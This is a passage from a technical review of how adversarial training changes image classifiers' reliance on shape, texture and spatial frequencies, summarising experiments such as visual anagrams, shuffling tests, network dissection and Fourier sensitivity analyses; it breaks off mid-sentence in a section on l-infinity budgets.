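In one experiment, VGG-19 classified 40 objects with the outline of one thing and the surface of another. Its first choice matched the outline for only five, all manufactured objects. In two other experiments, neither VGG-19 nor a second network ranked the correct label first for any of 20 photographs of glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, although people named them easily. VGG-19 ranked the correct label second for a glass grand piano, with a probability of 21%. But when Baker and colleagues tried five more glass pianos with very similar overall shapes, the network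 failed on all of them. They thought that some local feature of the first piano had probably led VGG-19 to rank the correct label so highly.

They then tested this idea on silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describes the two tests. One scrambled each object's parts, which destroyed its global shape but kept many of its local edges. The other kept the global shape and changed the edges locally. The group concluded that networks clearly use local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape.

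Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, disrupted the arrangement in another way. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. This was meant to make the overall shape wrong while leaving most of the local contour intact. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that the flip does little to a symmetrical shape and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. They designed a new test that did include robust models.

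### Visual anagrams

A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches in two different arrangements. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Each picture is supposed to look like a coherent object, so the test doesn't rely on breaking up an object, as shuffling a photograph does.

An image generator produces the pairs. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. For an anagram, each step goes like this:

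1. Estimate the noise to remove so that the picture looks more like the first animal.
2. Rearrange the patches into the second order and estimate the noise to remove so that this version looks more like the second animal.
3. Put the second estimate back into the first order, add the two estimates together and update the picture.

Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, all in the style of a black painting on a grey background. Their configural shape score is the share of pairs on which a network classifies both pictures correctly:

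$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of pairs, f(x) is the network's answer to picture x, and y is the correct animal. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could never get a pair right. Random guessing among the nine animals gets both right 1 time in 81, or 1.2%. Answering more randomly doesn't raise the score, so this measure avoids one of the main problems with shape bias.

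The team tested 86 trained networks. The standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 of 72 pairs). The best networks came close to the human score, and most of those were large transformers trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures. Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't predict the scores well. Two transformers of the same size, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.4% and 75.0%, scored 23.6% and 77.8%.

Adversarial training, training on stylized images, and a method that silences all but the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. In the adversarially trained networks, shape bias rose with the perturbation budget, but the configural score did not. These comparisons correct shape bias for accuracy, so the rise isn't just an effect of noisier answers.

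This is the most direct evidence so far on whether robust networks use global arrangement better, and it suggests, though not conclusively, that they don't. With 72 pairs, a score near 17% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small improvement. Robust networks are also less accurate in general, and that loss might have cancelled out a gain in configural ability. But the test would very likely have detected an improvement close in size to the rise in shape bias.

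Local cues could also inflate the configural score. Where two patches meet, they form a small pattern that differs between arrangements, and a network might use that pattern. Doshi and colleagues therefore tested BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each respond to a region no more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, close to chance, although the best of them classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This rules out very small junctions as a sufficient cue, but not larger ones, since the patches are 64 pixels wide and an ordinary ResNet-50 can combine information across several of them.

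The shuffling and anagram results are compatible. A network that stops using texture has fewer cues left, so disturbing the contours or layout will hurt its performance more, even if it has become no better at using the layout.

### Are standard networks biased toward texture in the first place?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This challenges the usual account that adversarial training moves networks from texture to shape. They give three reasons why the cue-conflict test hides this reliance on local shape. The "texture" in a cue-conflict image includes colours and pieces of contour. It also covers the background, which gives it an advantage. Finally, participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have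 nudged them toward shape.

Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy falls. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a standard ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- A 3 × 3 shuffle disrupts global shape.
- A 6 × 6 shuffle disrupts local shape as well.
- A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their values are similar, smooths texture but keeps strong edges.
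- Conversion to greyscale removes colour.

Twenty people saw each picture for 200 ms, in only one version, and chose its name from an alphabetical list instead of choosing an icon. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
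| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when a filter removed fine texture, but only about a quarter after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with exceptions including corn, zebras and stone walls. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone.

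These results show that standard networks use more than texture, but the paper's title overstates them. By the team's measures, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment leaves about half of the fine texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape, so the shuffle was always likely to do more damage. The measures also miss the false edges that shuffling adds, because they cap the texture score at its original value. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial blocks may themselves affect networks.

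What counts as shape is also unclear. A feature that survives a 3 × 3 shuffle but not a 6 × 6 one might be a piece of shape, such as a wheel, or a texture with large elements, such as a giraffe's patches.

The study didn't test any adversarially trained models, so its implications for them can only be inferred. If standard networks already depend on local shape, adversarial training may replace some local features, such as fine surface detail, with others, such as stronger and larger contours. Shape bias would then rise without the networks making better use of global arrangement, as in the anagram test.

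People kept more of their accuracy than any of the networks did after both shuffles, presumably because they can recognise a dog from its face alone, so a large loss under shuffling is not a sign of humanlike vision. On this measure, the robust networks of Zhang and Zhu and of Chen and colleagues are further from people than standard networks are. The tasks differ, though, and choosing among 16 easy categories is simpler than choosing among 257 or 1,000.

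Burgert and colleagues also describe a version of the test that could help separate the explanations. It rotates each patch in place, which breaks contours and creates seams but keeps the layout. If rotation hurt robust networks as much as shuffling does, the loss of layout would probably not explain the drop from shuffling.

### Saliency maps show contours

Another approach is to look at which parts of a picture influence a network's answer. A saliency map gives each pixel a value for how strongly a small change there would alter the network's output. Zhang and Zhu used SmoothGrad, which averages this over noisy copies of the picture to remove random speckle:

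$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \log p_c(x+g_i)}{\partial x}$$

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c and each g_i is a different sample of random noise. They averaged 100 copies. They chose a gradient method because an earlier comparison had found that many other saliency methods failed basic checks.

The maps of robust networks were sparse and followed the contours of objects, while those of standard networks were noisy and less closely tied to shape. The difference persisted on images with altered textures. The difference may also depend on the kind of attack used in training. A network trained against an attack that shifts pixels slightly, instead of changing their values, produced quite different maps from the PGD-trained network.

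The maps suggest that robust networks rely on contours, but they can't show whether the arrangement of those contours matters. A network that recognised an ear, a paw and a tail separately could still have a map that traced the whole cat. Adversarial training probably also explains some of the maps' sparsity, because it penalises the network when small pixel changes affect its answer.

A network can also have a strong shape bias without using an object's whole outline. Doshi and colleagues made similar maps for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images and found that its decisions often depended on small, texture-rich fragments rather than the whole object.

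### More texture detectors, fewer object detectors

Chen and colleagues looked at individual channels inside the networks. A channel is the output of one learned filter across the whole picture, so it forms a map of where the filter responds. They used Network Dissection, a method that compares these maps with pictures in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. The match between a channel and a concept is

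$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the channel responds and the concept is present}}{\text{area where either is true}}$$

and each channel takes the label of the concept it matches best.

Adversarial training increased shape bias, but it also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors rose by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The changes were often largest in the higher layers, which are closest to the output.

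The remaining object detectors also tended to match simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. It also gained many texture detectors for plain patterns such as stripes and bands. Its channels responded to fewer concepts, averaging 22 each compared with 26 in the standard network.

Training on stylized images produces a similar change. The ResNet-50 trained this way, which has an even stronger shape bias, also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs made it biased toward texture again and gave it more object detectors.

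To find out what each channel contributes, Chen and colleagues switched the channels off one at a time in the two AlexNets and reran the cue-conflict test. A channel's shape score is the number of images that the network classified by shape until that channel was switched off. Its texture score is the same count for images classified by texture.

Channels with texture labels also affected shape answers. One channel in the standard AlexNet, labelled "spiralled", responds to circular patterns such as clock faces and car wheels. Switching it off changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers, and the affected shape answers included clocks. Switching off a channel labelled "banded" in the robust AlexNet changed 17 shape answers and 19 texture answers. That channel helped with both the shapes and the textures of knives and bottles.

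This partly explains how a network can prefer shape with fewer object detectors. The final layers combine the outputs of many channels, so a network doesn't need a "bottle" channel to recognise a bottle's shape. Channels for vertical bands and curved edges may be enough. Network Dissection's labels can also mislead. The method has no category for a single line or a silhouette, so a channel that responds to edges may be labelled "striped". A "dog" channel might respond mainly to fur, so losing 30 of them could mean losing fur detectors, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

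They also concluded that channels in the robust AlexNet are generalists, because the average texture-labelled channel had roughly equal shape and texture scores, whereas in the standard AlexNet the texture score was almost twice the shape score. That comparison is less secure because the scores are raw counts, and the standard AlexNet gives nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers, so it has more texture answers to disrupt. As a proportion of the answers of each kind, switching off a texture-labelled channel disrupted more shape answers in the standard network and more texture answers in the robust one. The ablations show that texture-labelled channels contribute to shape answers, but removing one channel at a time can't test whether the network combines channels according to where they respond.

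## Which spatial frequencies do they rely on?

On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high spatial frequencies to low ones, and every method of measuring this shift gives similar results. The shift is less clear on ImageNet, where robust networks use high frequencies less than standard networks do, but there is little evidence that they use low frequencies better.

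### Sensitivity to a frequency and use of it

A network is sensitive to a frequency band if adding noise in that band changes its answers. It uses the band if its answers depend on the information that images already contain there. Adding noise and computing gradients both measure sensitivity, while filtering a band out of the images measures how much the network uses it.

A network's sensitivity to a frequency can differ from its use of that frequency because photographs have much more amplitude at low frequencies. Suppose a simple network's score is a weighted sum of the amplitudes of the gratings in an image, with a weight of 1 for the gratings at 5 and 50 cycles per image. In line with the 1/f rule, a photograph might have an amplitude of 10 at 5 cycles and 1 at 50 cycles. Adding 2 to either amplitude raises the score by 2, so the network is equally sensitive to both frequencies. But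 filtering out the 5-cycle grating lowers the score by 10, while filtering out the 50-cycle grating lowers it by only 1. An attacker could change the score as much at 50 cycles as at 5, even though the network gets little of its evidence from the 50-cycle grating.

### Adding noise at one frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured sensitivity with Fourier heat maps, which show how much noise at each frequency harms a network. They made a map like this:

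1. Choose one grating, U, and scale it so that its ℓ2 norm is 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign r, and add it to a test picture X to get X + rvU. Do this separately for each colour channel.
3. Repeat this for many test pictures and record the network's error rate.
4. Use the error rate to colour the point on the map that stands for that grating's frequency and direction.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every other grating.

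Frequency increases from the centre of the map to its edges. Every grating has the same norm, so differences across the map come only from frequency and direction.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. It used 1,000 test images and perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4. If that norm applies to each colour channel, the perturbation changes a typical pixel value by about an eighth of the full brightness range, which is easy to see. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could reach an ℓ2 norm of only about 1 per channel. The map therefore covers much larger changes than adversarial training normally prepares a network for.

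The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust and noise-trained networks did far better at high frequencies, but their low-error area at the centre of the map was smaller, a loss Yin and colleagues call "subtle but distinct".

A second test used noise that covered a range of frequencies. The noise was Gaussian, passed through a low-pass or high-pass filter and then rescaled to a norm of 8, so a narrow band contained as much noise as a wide one. With high-frequency noise, the robust and noise-trained networks did much better than the standard one. The narrowest low-frequency band contained only changes in overall brightness and gratings with at most one cycle across or down the picture, so this noise looks like a tint or a smooth gradient. With this noise, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the others.

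The low-frequency result is less secure than the high-frequency one. Even on unaltered pictures, the robust network made more than three times as many errors as the standard one (12.8% against 3.7%), so making twice as many under noise does not by itself show a new weakness. The noise-trained network gives better evidence because its error rate on unaltered pictures was only 6.3%. The robust network also lost a disproportionate amount of accuracy on foggy pictures, which suggests that the weakness is real, since fog mostly changes low frequencies.

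Yin and colleagues also made heat maps for ImageNet networks, but none of these networks was adversarially trained. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on noisy images and one trained with AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations. The noise-trained network was again more robust than the standard one at high frequencies and less robust at low ones. Adversarial training could plausibly have a similar effect on ImageNet, but this is only indirect evidence.

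### Finding the frequencies in the input gradient

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured the frequency sensitivity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.

This works because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, much as a rotation does. The transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels is then the gradient with respect to the gratings. In other words, it shows how quickly the loss would change if each grating in the picture changed. If F(u, v) is the transformed gradient, the share of sensitivity at frequency k is

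$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

where r(u, v) is the frequency of a grating, rounded to the nearest whole number of cycles. The sum leaves out overall brightness.

For example, a row of four pixels might have the gradient 3, −1, −1, −1. This splits into a slow wave with energy 8 and a fast wave with energy 4, so two thirds of the network's sensitivity is at the lower frequency.

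On average over 1,000 validation pictures, the standard ImageNet networks were generally sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, but InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones. Networks of several architectures were most sensitive to low frequencies when adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Training on noisy pictures shifted sensitivity toward low frequencies only slightly, much less than adversarial training did.

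The frequencies to which standard networks were most sensitive also depended on the dataset. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, but those trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, were most sensitive to low frequencies even without adversarial training.

This measure doesn't require choosing a noise level, but it describes only very small changes to an image. It also gives each frequency's share of the total sensitivity, not the absolute amount, so it can't show whether a robust network is more sensitive to low frequencies than a standard one. If adversarial training reduced sensitivity at all frequencies, but most at high ones, the low-frequency share would still rise.

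A network that is sensitive to low frequencies can still perform poorly on images that contain mostly low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training on Stylized-ImageNet also shifted a network's sensitivity toward lower frequencies, yet the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on that dataset performed poorly on blurred images.

### Where do attacks put their changes?

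PGD follows the input gradient, so its perturbations should have most of their energy at the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted perturbation energy and network sensitivity together and found that they closely matched. Attack spectra are useful, but they therefore don't independently confirm the gradient results.

Two studies seem to disagree about the frequency spectra of adversarial perturbations. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image, subtracted the original from each successful attack and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the differences. The perturbations were spread about evenly across frequencies for the standard network but concentrated at low frequencies for the robust one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, conclude as a general finding that clean and adversarial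 images differ mainly at low frequencies.

The disagreement mostly disappears when we account for which network was attacked. Huang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, but the differences they studied came from attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-20. Their result agrees with what Yin's team found for a robust network, but it is not evidence about attacks on standard networks.

Normalisation adds to the confusion. Huang and colleagues normalised their spectra for display, so the brightness shows how the change is distributed across frequencies but not how large it is. Yin and colleagues describe attacks on the standard network as both evenly spread across frequencies and more concentrated at high frequencies. Both descriptions are correct. The attacks have a flat spectrum, while the amplitude of natural photographs falls steeply with frequency, so the attacks are more concentrated at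 high frequencies than the photographs are.

The frequencies a network relies on also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to measure how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected the output of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the strongest effects from high frequencies to low ones. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the strongest effects were already at low to middle frequencies in the standard networks, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

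| Study | Network | Dataset | Where the attack or its effect is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Standard | CIFAR-10 | Spread about evenly |
| Yin and colleagues | Robust | CIFAR-10 | Low frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues | Robust | CIFAR-10 | Low frequencies |
| Maiya and colleagues | Standard | CIFAR-10 | High frequencies |
| Maiya and colleagues | Robust | CIFAR-10 | Low frequencies |
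| Maiya and colleagues | Standard | ImageNet | Low to middle frequencies |
| Maiya and colleagues | Robust | ImageNet | Low to middle frequencies, more concentrated |

Maiya and colleagues concluded that the difference between datasets was due to the datasets themselves and not to picture size, after shrinking the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet pictures and retraining the networks. Size could have mattered because a CIFAR-10 picture can hold at most 16 cycles across, which is a low frequency in a 224-pixel ImageNet picture. The pattern also held for a different architecture, VGG-16, and for ℓ2 attacks.

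They then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the robust one to low-frequency attacks. On ImageNet, the pattern across frequencies was about the same for both networks, and adversarial training improved resistance at every frequency. The ImageNet results are compatible with the low-frequency weakness in the heat maps, because the heat maps came from CIFAR-10 and used much larger, random disturbances.

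The ImageNet attack spectra in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) seem harder to fit with these results. Attacks on a standard network had little power at the lowest frequencies and more toward the high end. At least part of the difference is probably because Shao, Ren and colleagues summed the power over all gratings of the same frequency, whereas Maiya and colleagues showed each grating's power separately. There are about ten times as many gratings at 100 cycles as at 10, so a flat spectrum would rise tenfold between those frequencies when summed this way.

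Shao and colleagues compared the standard network with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, not with adversarially trained ones. This training made the networks somewhat more resistant to attack. Attacks on the more resistant networks had less power above 56 cycles and more below 3.5 cycles, as a simple shift from high to low would predict. However, they also had more power between 28 and 56 cycles and less between 7 and 14, a kind of pattern that dividing the spectrum into "low" and "high" can hide.

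### Filtering the pictures

Filtering tests come closer to measuring which information a network uses. Low and high frequencies both contain useful information. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures, accuracy was above 30% with low-pass pictures that looked like blobs of colour and about 50% with high-pass pictures whose remaining detail was almost invisible to people.

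Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 25-class subset of ImageNet, then tested them on low-pass filtered images. The robust networks had an ℓ2 budget of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the ImageNet subset.

| Test pictures | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfiltered | 94.9% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 11 cycles | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 7 cycles | 24.9% | 76.1% |
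| CIFAR-10, up to 5 cycles | 18.6% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet subset, unfiltered | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet subset, up to 37 cycles | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet subset, up to 20 cycles | 54.2% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy collapsed, while the robust network's dropped little until the strongest filter. The standard network failed because it had learned to depend on high frequencies, not because the filtered images contained too little information. A different network, which Yin and colleagues trained with a low-pass filter at a cutoff similar to the 7-cycle one, reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10.

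On the ImageNet subset, with only frequencies up to 20 cycles left, the standard network kept 64% of its original accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 66%. A third network, which Krishnamachari and colleagues trained with a penalty on sensitivity to higher frequencies, scored 67.8% on the same images, so there was room for improvement. Adversarial training can therefore concentrate a network's sensitivity at low frequencies without making it much better at recognising objects from them.

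Gavrikov and colleagues found a similar result when they tested the full ImageNet classifiers on the high-pass and low-pass images in the model-vs-human benchmark. The robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Model | Training | High-pass accuracy | Low-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 32.7% | 37.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust, ℓ2 | 24.1% | 35.4% |
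| ResNet-18 | Robust, ℓ∞ | 25.9% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Robust, ℓ2 | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Robust, ℓ∞ | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Robust, ℓ2 | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Robust, ℓ∞ | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | Standard | 69.8% | 46.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | Robust, ℓ∞ | 37.0% | 39.8% |

High-pass accuracy fell in every case, by 3 to 9 points in the ResNets and by 33 points in the transformer. Low-pass accuracy changed by less than 3 points in the ResNets. Two of the ℓ2-trained networks in Gavrikov and colleagues' table improved slightly on low-pass images, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

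The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 recognised low-pass pictures barely more often than the standard network did, but this is a relative improvement because it lost 13 points on ordinary photographs. The choice of norm also had some effect, as the ℓ∞-trained ResNets did better than the ℓ2-trained ones on high-pass pictures, and two of the three did worse on low-pass ones.

Other filtering tests also suggest that robust networks get little from high frequencies. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the Fourier coefficients in CIFAR-10 images, their robust ResNet-20's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) found that restoring the highest frequencies to low-pass CIFAR and ImageNet images helped standard networks more than adversarially trained ones.

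*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes robust networks' lower accuracy on ordinary pictures to their neglect of high frequencies. It also reports that networks trained only on low-frequency information had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack, so relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust.

A filtered picture also looks unlike anything in a normal training set, so a fall in accuracy may reflect unfamiliarity as well as missing information. Maiya and colleagues altered pictures less by removing one frequency at a time, and recorded how much the network's output for a class changed. In their ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks, low frequencies already mattered most before adversarial training, and the changes after it were spread across all frequencies. Only CIFAR-10 showed the shift from high to low frequencies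 that earlier work had reported.

Training networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A standard ImageNet network therefore already relies heavily on low frequencies, which leaves less room for adversarial training to increase that reliance.

### Are the filters smoother?

If a robust network ignores high frequencies, one possible reason is that its filters are smoother. A smooth filter has similar neighbouring weights, so it averages nearby values and weakens fine detail. Chen and colleagues measured smoothness with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is lower for smoother filters.

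| Mean total variation | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 | −42% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 | −38% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 | +9% |

They conclude that robust networks have much smoother filters on average, but this holds for only two of the three. In the robust ResNet-50, average total variation was higher than in the standard network. Its first-layer filters were smoother, so the increase must come from later layers. Doubling every weight also doubles total variation, so unless the weights are rescaled first, a change in total variation could partly reflect a change in the size of the weights.

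The first layer may matter most for blocking noise in the input image. Chen and colleagues gave the standard and robust versions of AlexNet clean photographs and copies with Gaussian noise, then measured the total variation of each channel's output. Noise made the standard network's first-layer outputs rougher but hardly changed the robust network's. The robust network's outputs also changed less in later layers. They published this test only for AlexNet, whose filters had become much smoother overall, so it can't show whether the robust ResNet-50 blocks noise in the same way.

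Huang and colleagues also found smoother first-layer filters in their robust CIFAR-10 network. They then measured the ratio of the constant part of the first layer's output (its average across the picture) to the part that varies. This ratio rose from about 1 to 2.0 during standard training and from 1 to 6.4 during adversarial training. They interpret this as growing attention to low frequencies, but the constant part is only the zero frequency. The varying part includes both broad gradients and fine textures, so the ratio shows only that the output became more uniform.

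A network with smooth early filters can still rely on high frequencies, because later layers can amplify whatever high-frequency signal remains. Krishnamachari and colleagues make a similar point about methods that smooth a network's filters directly. Of the three networks that Chen and colleagues tested, the robust ResNet-50 had the strongest shape bias, even though its filters had not become smoother overall. So a network can have a strong shape bias without a general smoothing of its filters, although smoothing in the first layer could still contribute.

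## Why would adversarial training favour low frequencies and shape?

The usual explanation has two steps. First, fine detail in photographs is faint, so a small perturbation can reverse it, and a network trained against such perturbations learns to depend on the stronger variation at low frequencies. Second, low frequencies contain the layout of objects, so the network relies more on shape than texture. Experiments support the first step fairly well on CIFAR-10 and less well on ImageNet, and the evidence for the second step is weaker still.

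### An ℓ2 budget buys the same change at every frequency

A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, a result known as Parseval's theorem:

$$\sum_{x,y} |\delta(x,y)|^2 = \sum_{u,v} |\hat\delta(u,v)|^2$$

Here δ is the perturbation and δ̂ its transform. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can therefore add a grating of the same strength at any frequency. But under the 1/f rule, a photograph's gratings at 50 cycles per image are only about a tenth as strong as those at 5 cycles, so any difference between two classes at 50 cycles is probably small too. Perturbations of the same strength could therefore slightly weaken a class difference at 5 cycles but reverse one at 50.

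That reasoning applies to one grating at a time, but there are many more gratings at high frequencies. The range from 40 to 80 cycles has about 64 times as many as the range from 5 to 10, each with about 1/64 of the energy, so the two ranges have similar total energy. If a network could add up all the small high-frequency differences, reversing them would take at least as large a perturbation as reversing the low-frequency ones.

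The argument therefore also depends on high-frequency differences being less consistent from picture to picture. This is plausible, because moving an object two pixels sideways in a 224-pixel picture shifts a 50-cycle grating by almost half a cycle, which nearly reverses it, but shifts a 5-cycle grating by less than a twentieth of a cycle. Convolutional networks can partly compensate for this shift because they detect a pattern wherever it appears.

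### The worst case for a linear classifier

The effect of an attack is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each value of the input x by a weight in w and adds up the results to get wᵀx. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx. Its margin, y·wᵀx, is positive when the prediction is correct.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·wᵀδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation no longer than ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂. The attacker achieves this by pushing directly against the weights, with δ = −εy·w/‖w‖₂. The worst-case margin is therefore

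$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w^\top(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w^\top x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_2.$$

Doubling all the weights doubles both terms, so scaling up a classifier can't offset the penalty. Its weight has to be divided differently among the inputs. By Parseval's theorem, ‖w‖₂ is the same whether the weights apply to pixels or to gratings, so a given weight adds the same penalty at every frequency. The benefit of that weight depends on how much the classes differ at that frequency, which could favour low frequencies.

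Deep networks are almost linear over a small enough region, so the worst-case loss there is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. This approximation gets worse as ε grows, so the formula is a guide to what adversarial training encourages but doesn't prove what a ResNet-50 will learn.

An ordinary penalty on large weights loosely resembles the ε‖w‖₂ term, but in a deep network the size of the weights differs from the size of the input gradient. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that such a penalty moved a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from texture toward shape. The paper also treats texture as high-frequency and shape as low-frequency, which assumes the link that needs explaining. Many standard networks are trained with a weight penalty and still rely on high frequencies or texture.

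*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites work showing that neural networks learn low-frequency functions first. This does not by itself explain a preference for low spatial frequencies, because a low-frequency function in that theory is one whose output changes slowly as its input changes. A linear classifier that relies entirely on a 50-cycle grating is as smooth a function as one that relies on a 5-cycle grating.

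### An example with two features

Suppose pictures from two equally common classes have two features that vary independently. The low-frequency feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The high-frequency feature averages +0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The high-frequency feature is smaller but more reliable, because its averages are five standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the low-frequency feature. Used alone, the low-frequency feature gives the wrong answer 2.3% of the time, and the high-frequency feature does so about three times in ten million.

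If an attacker moves the feature in use by 1, the low-frequency average falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy falls to 84.1%. The high-frequency average falls from 0.5 to −0.5, five standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so accuracy falls to almost zero.

A classifier can also combine the two features. The weights that give the best accuracy on clean pictures are proportional to each feature's average divided by its variance. This ratio is 2 for the low-frequency feature and 50 for the high-frequency one. The last row of the table instead uses the weights that give the best accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.

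| Linear classifier | High-frequency weight ÷ low-frequency weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency feature only | 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| High-frequency feature only | no low-frequency weight | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Both, best on clean pictures | 25 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Both, best under attack | 0.57 | 98.9% | 87.1% |

The most robust classifier still uses the high-frequency feature, but gives it much less weight, and loses about one point of clean accuracy.

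The high-frequency feature is fragile because its class difference is small compared with the attack budget. If its class averages were ±1.5, the attack would reduce them to ±0.5, still five standard deviations on the correct side, and the high-frequency feature would remain the better one. The example therefore explains a preference for low frequencies only to the extent that real photographs have larger class differences at low frequencies.

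### What changes under an ℓ∞ budget

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation moves every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, so the penalty becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

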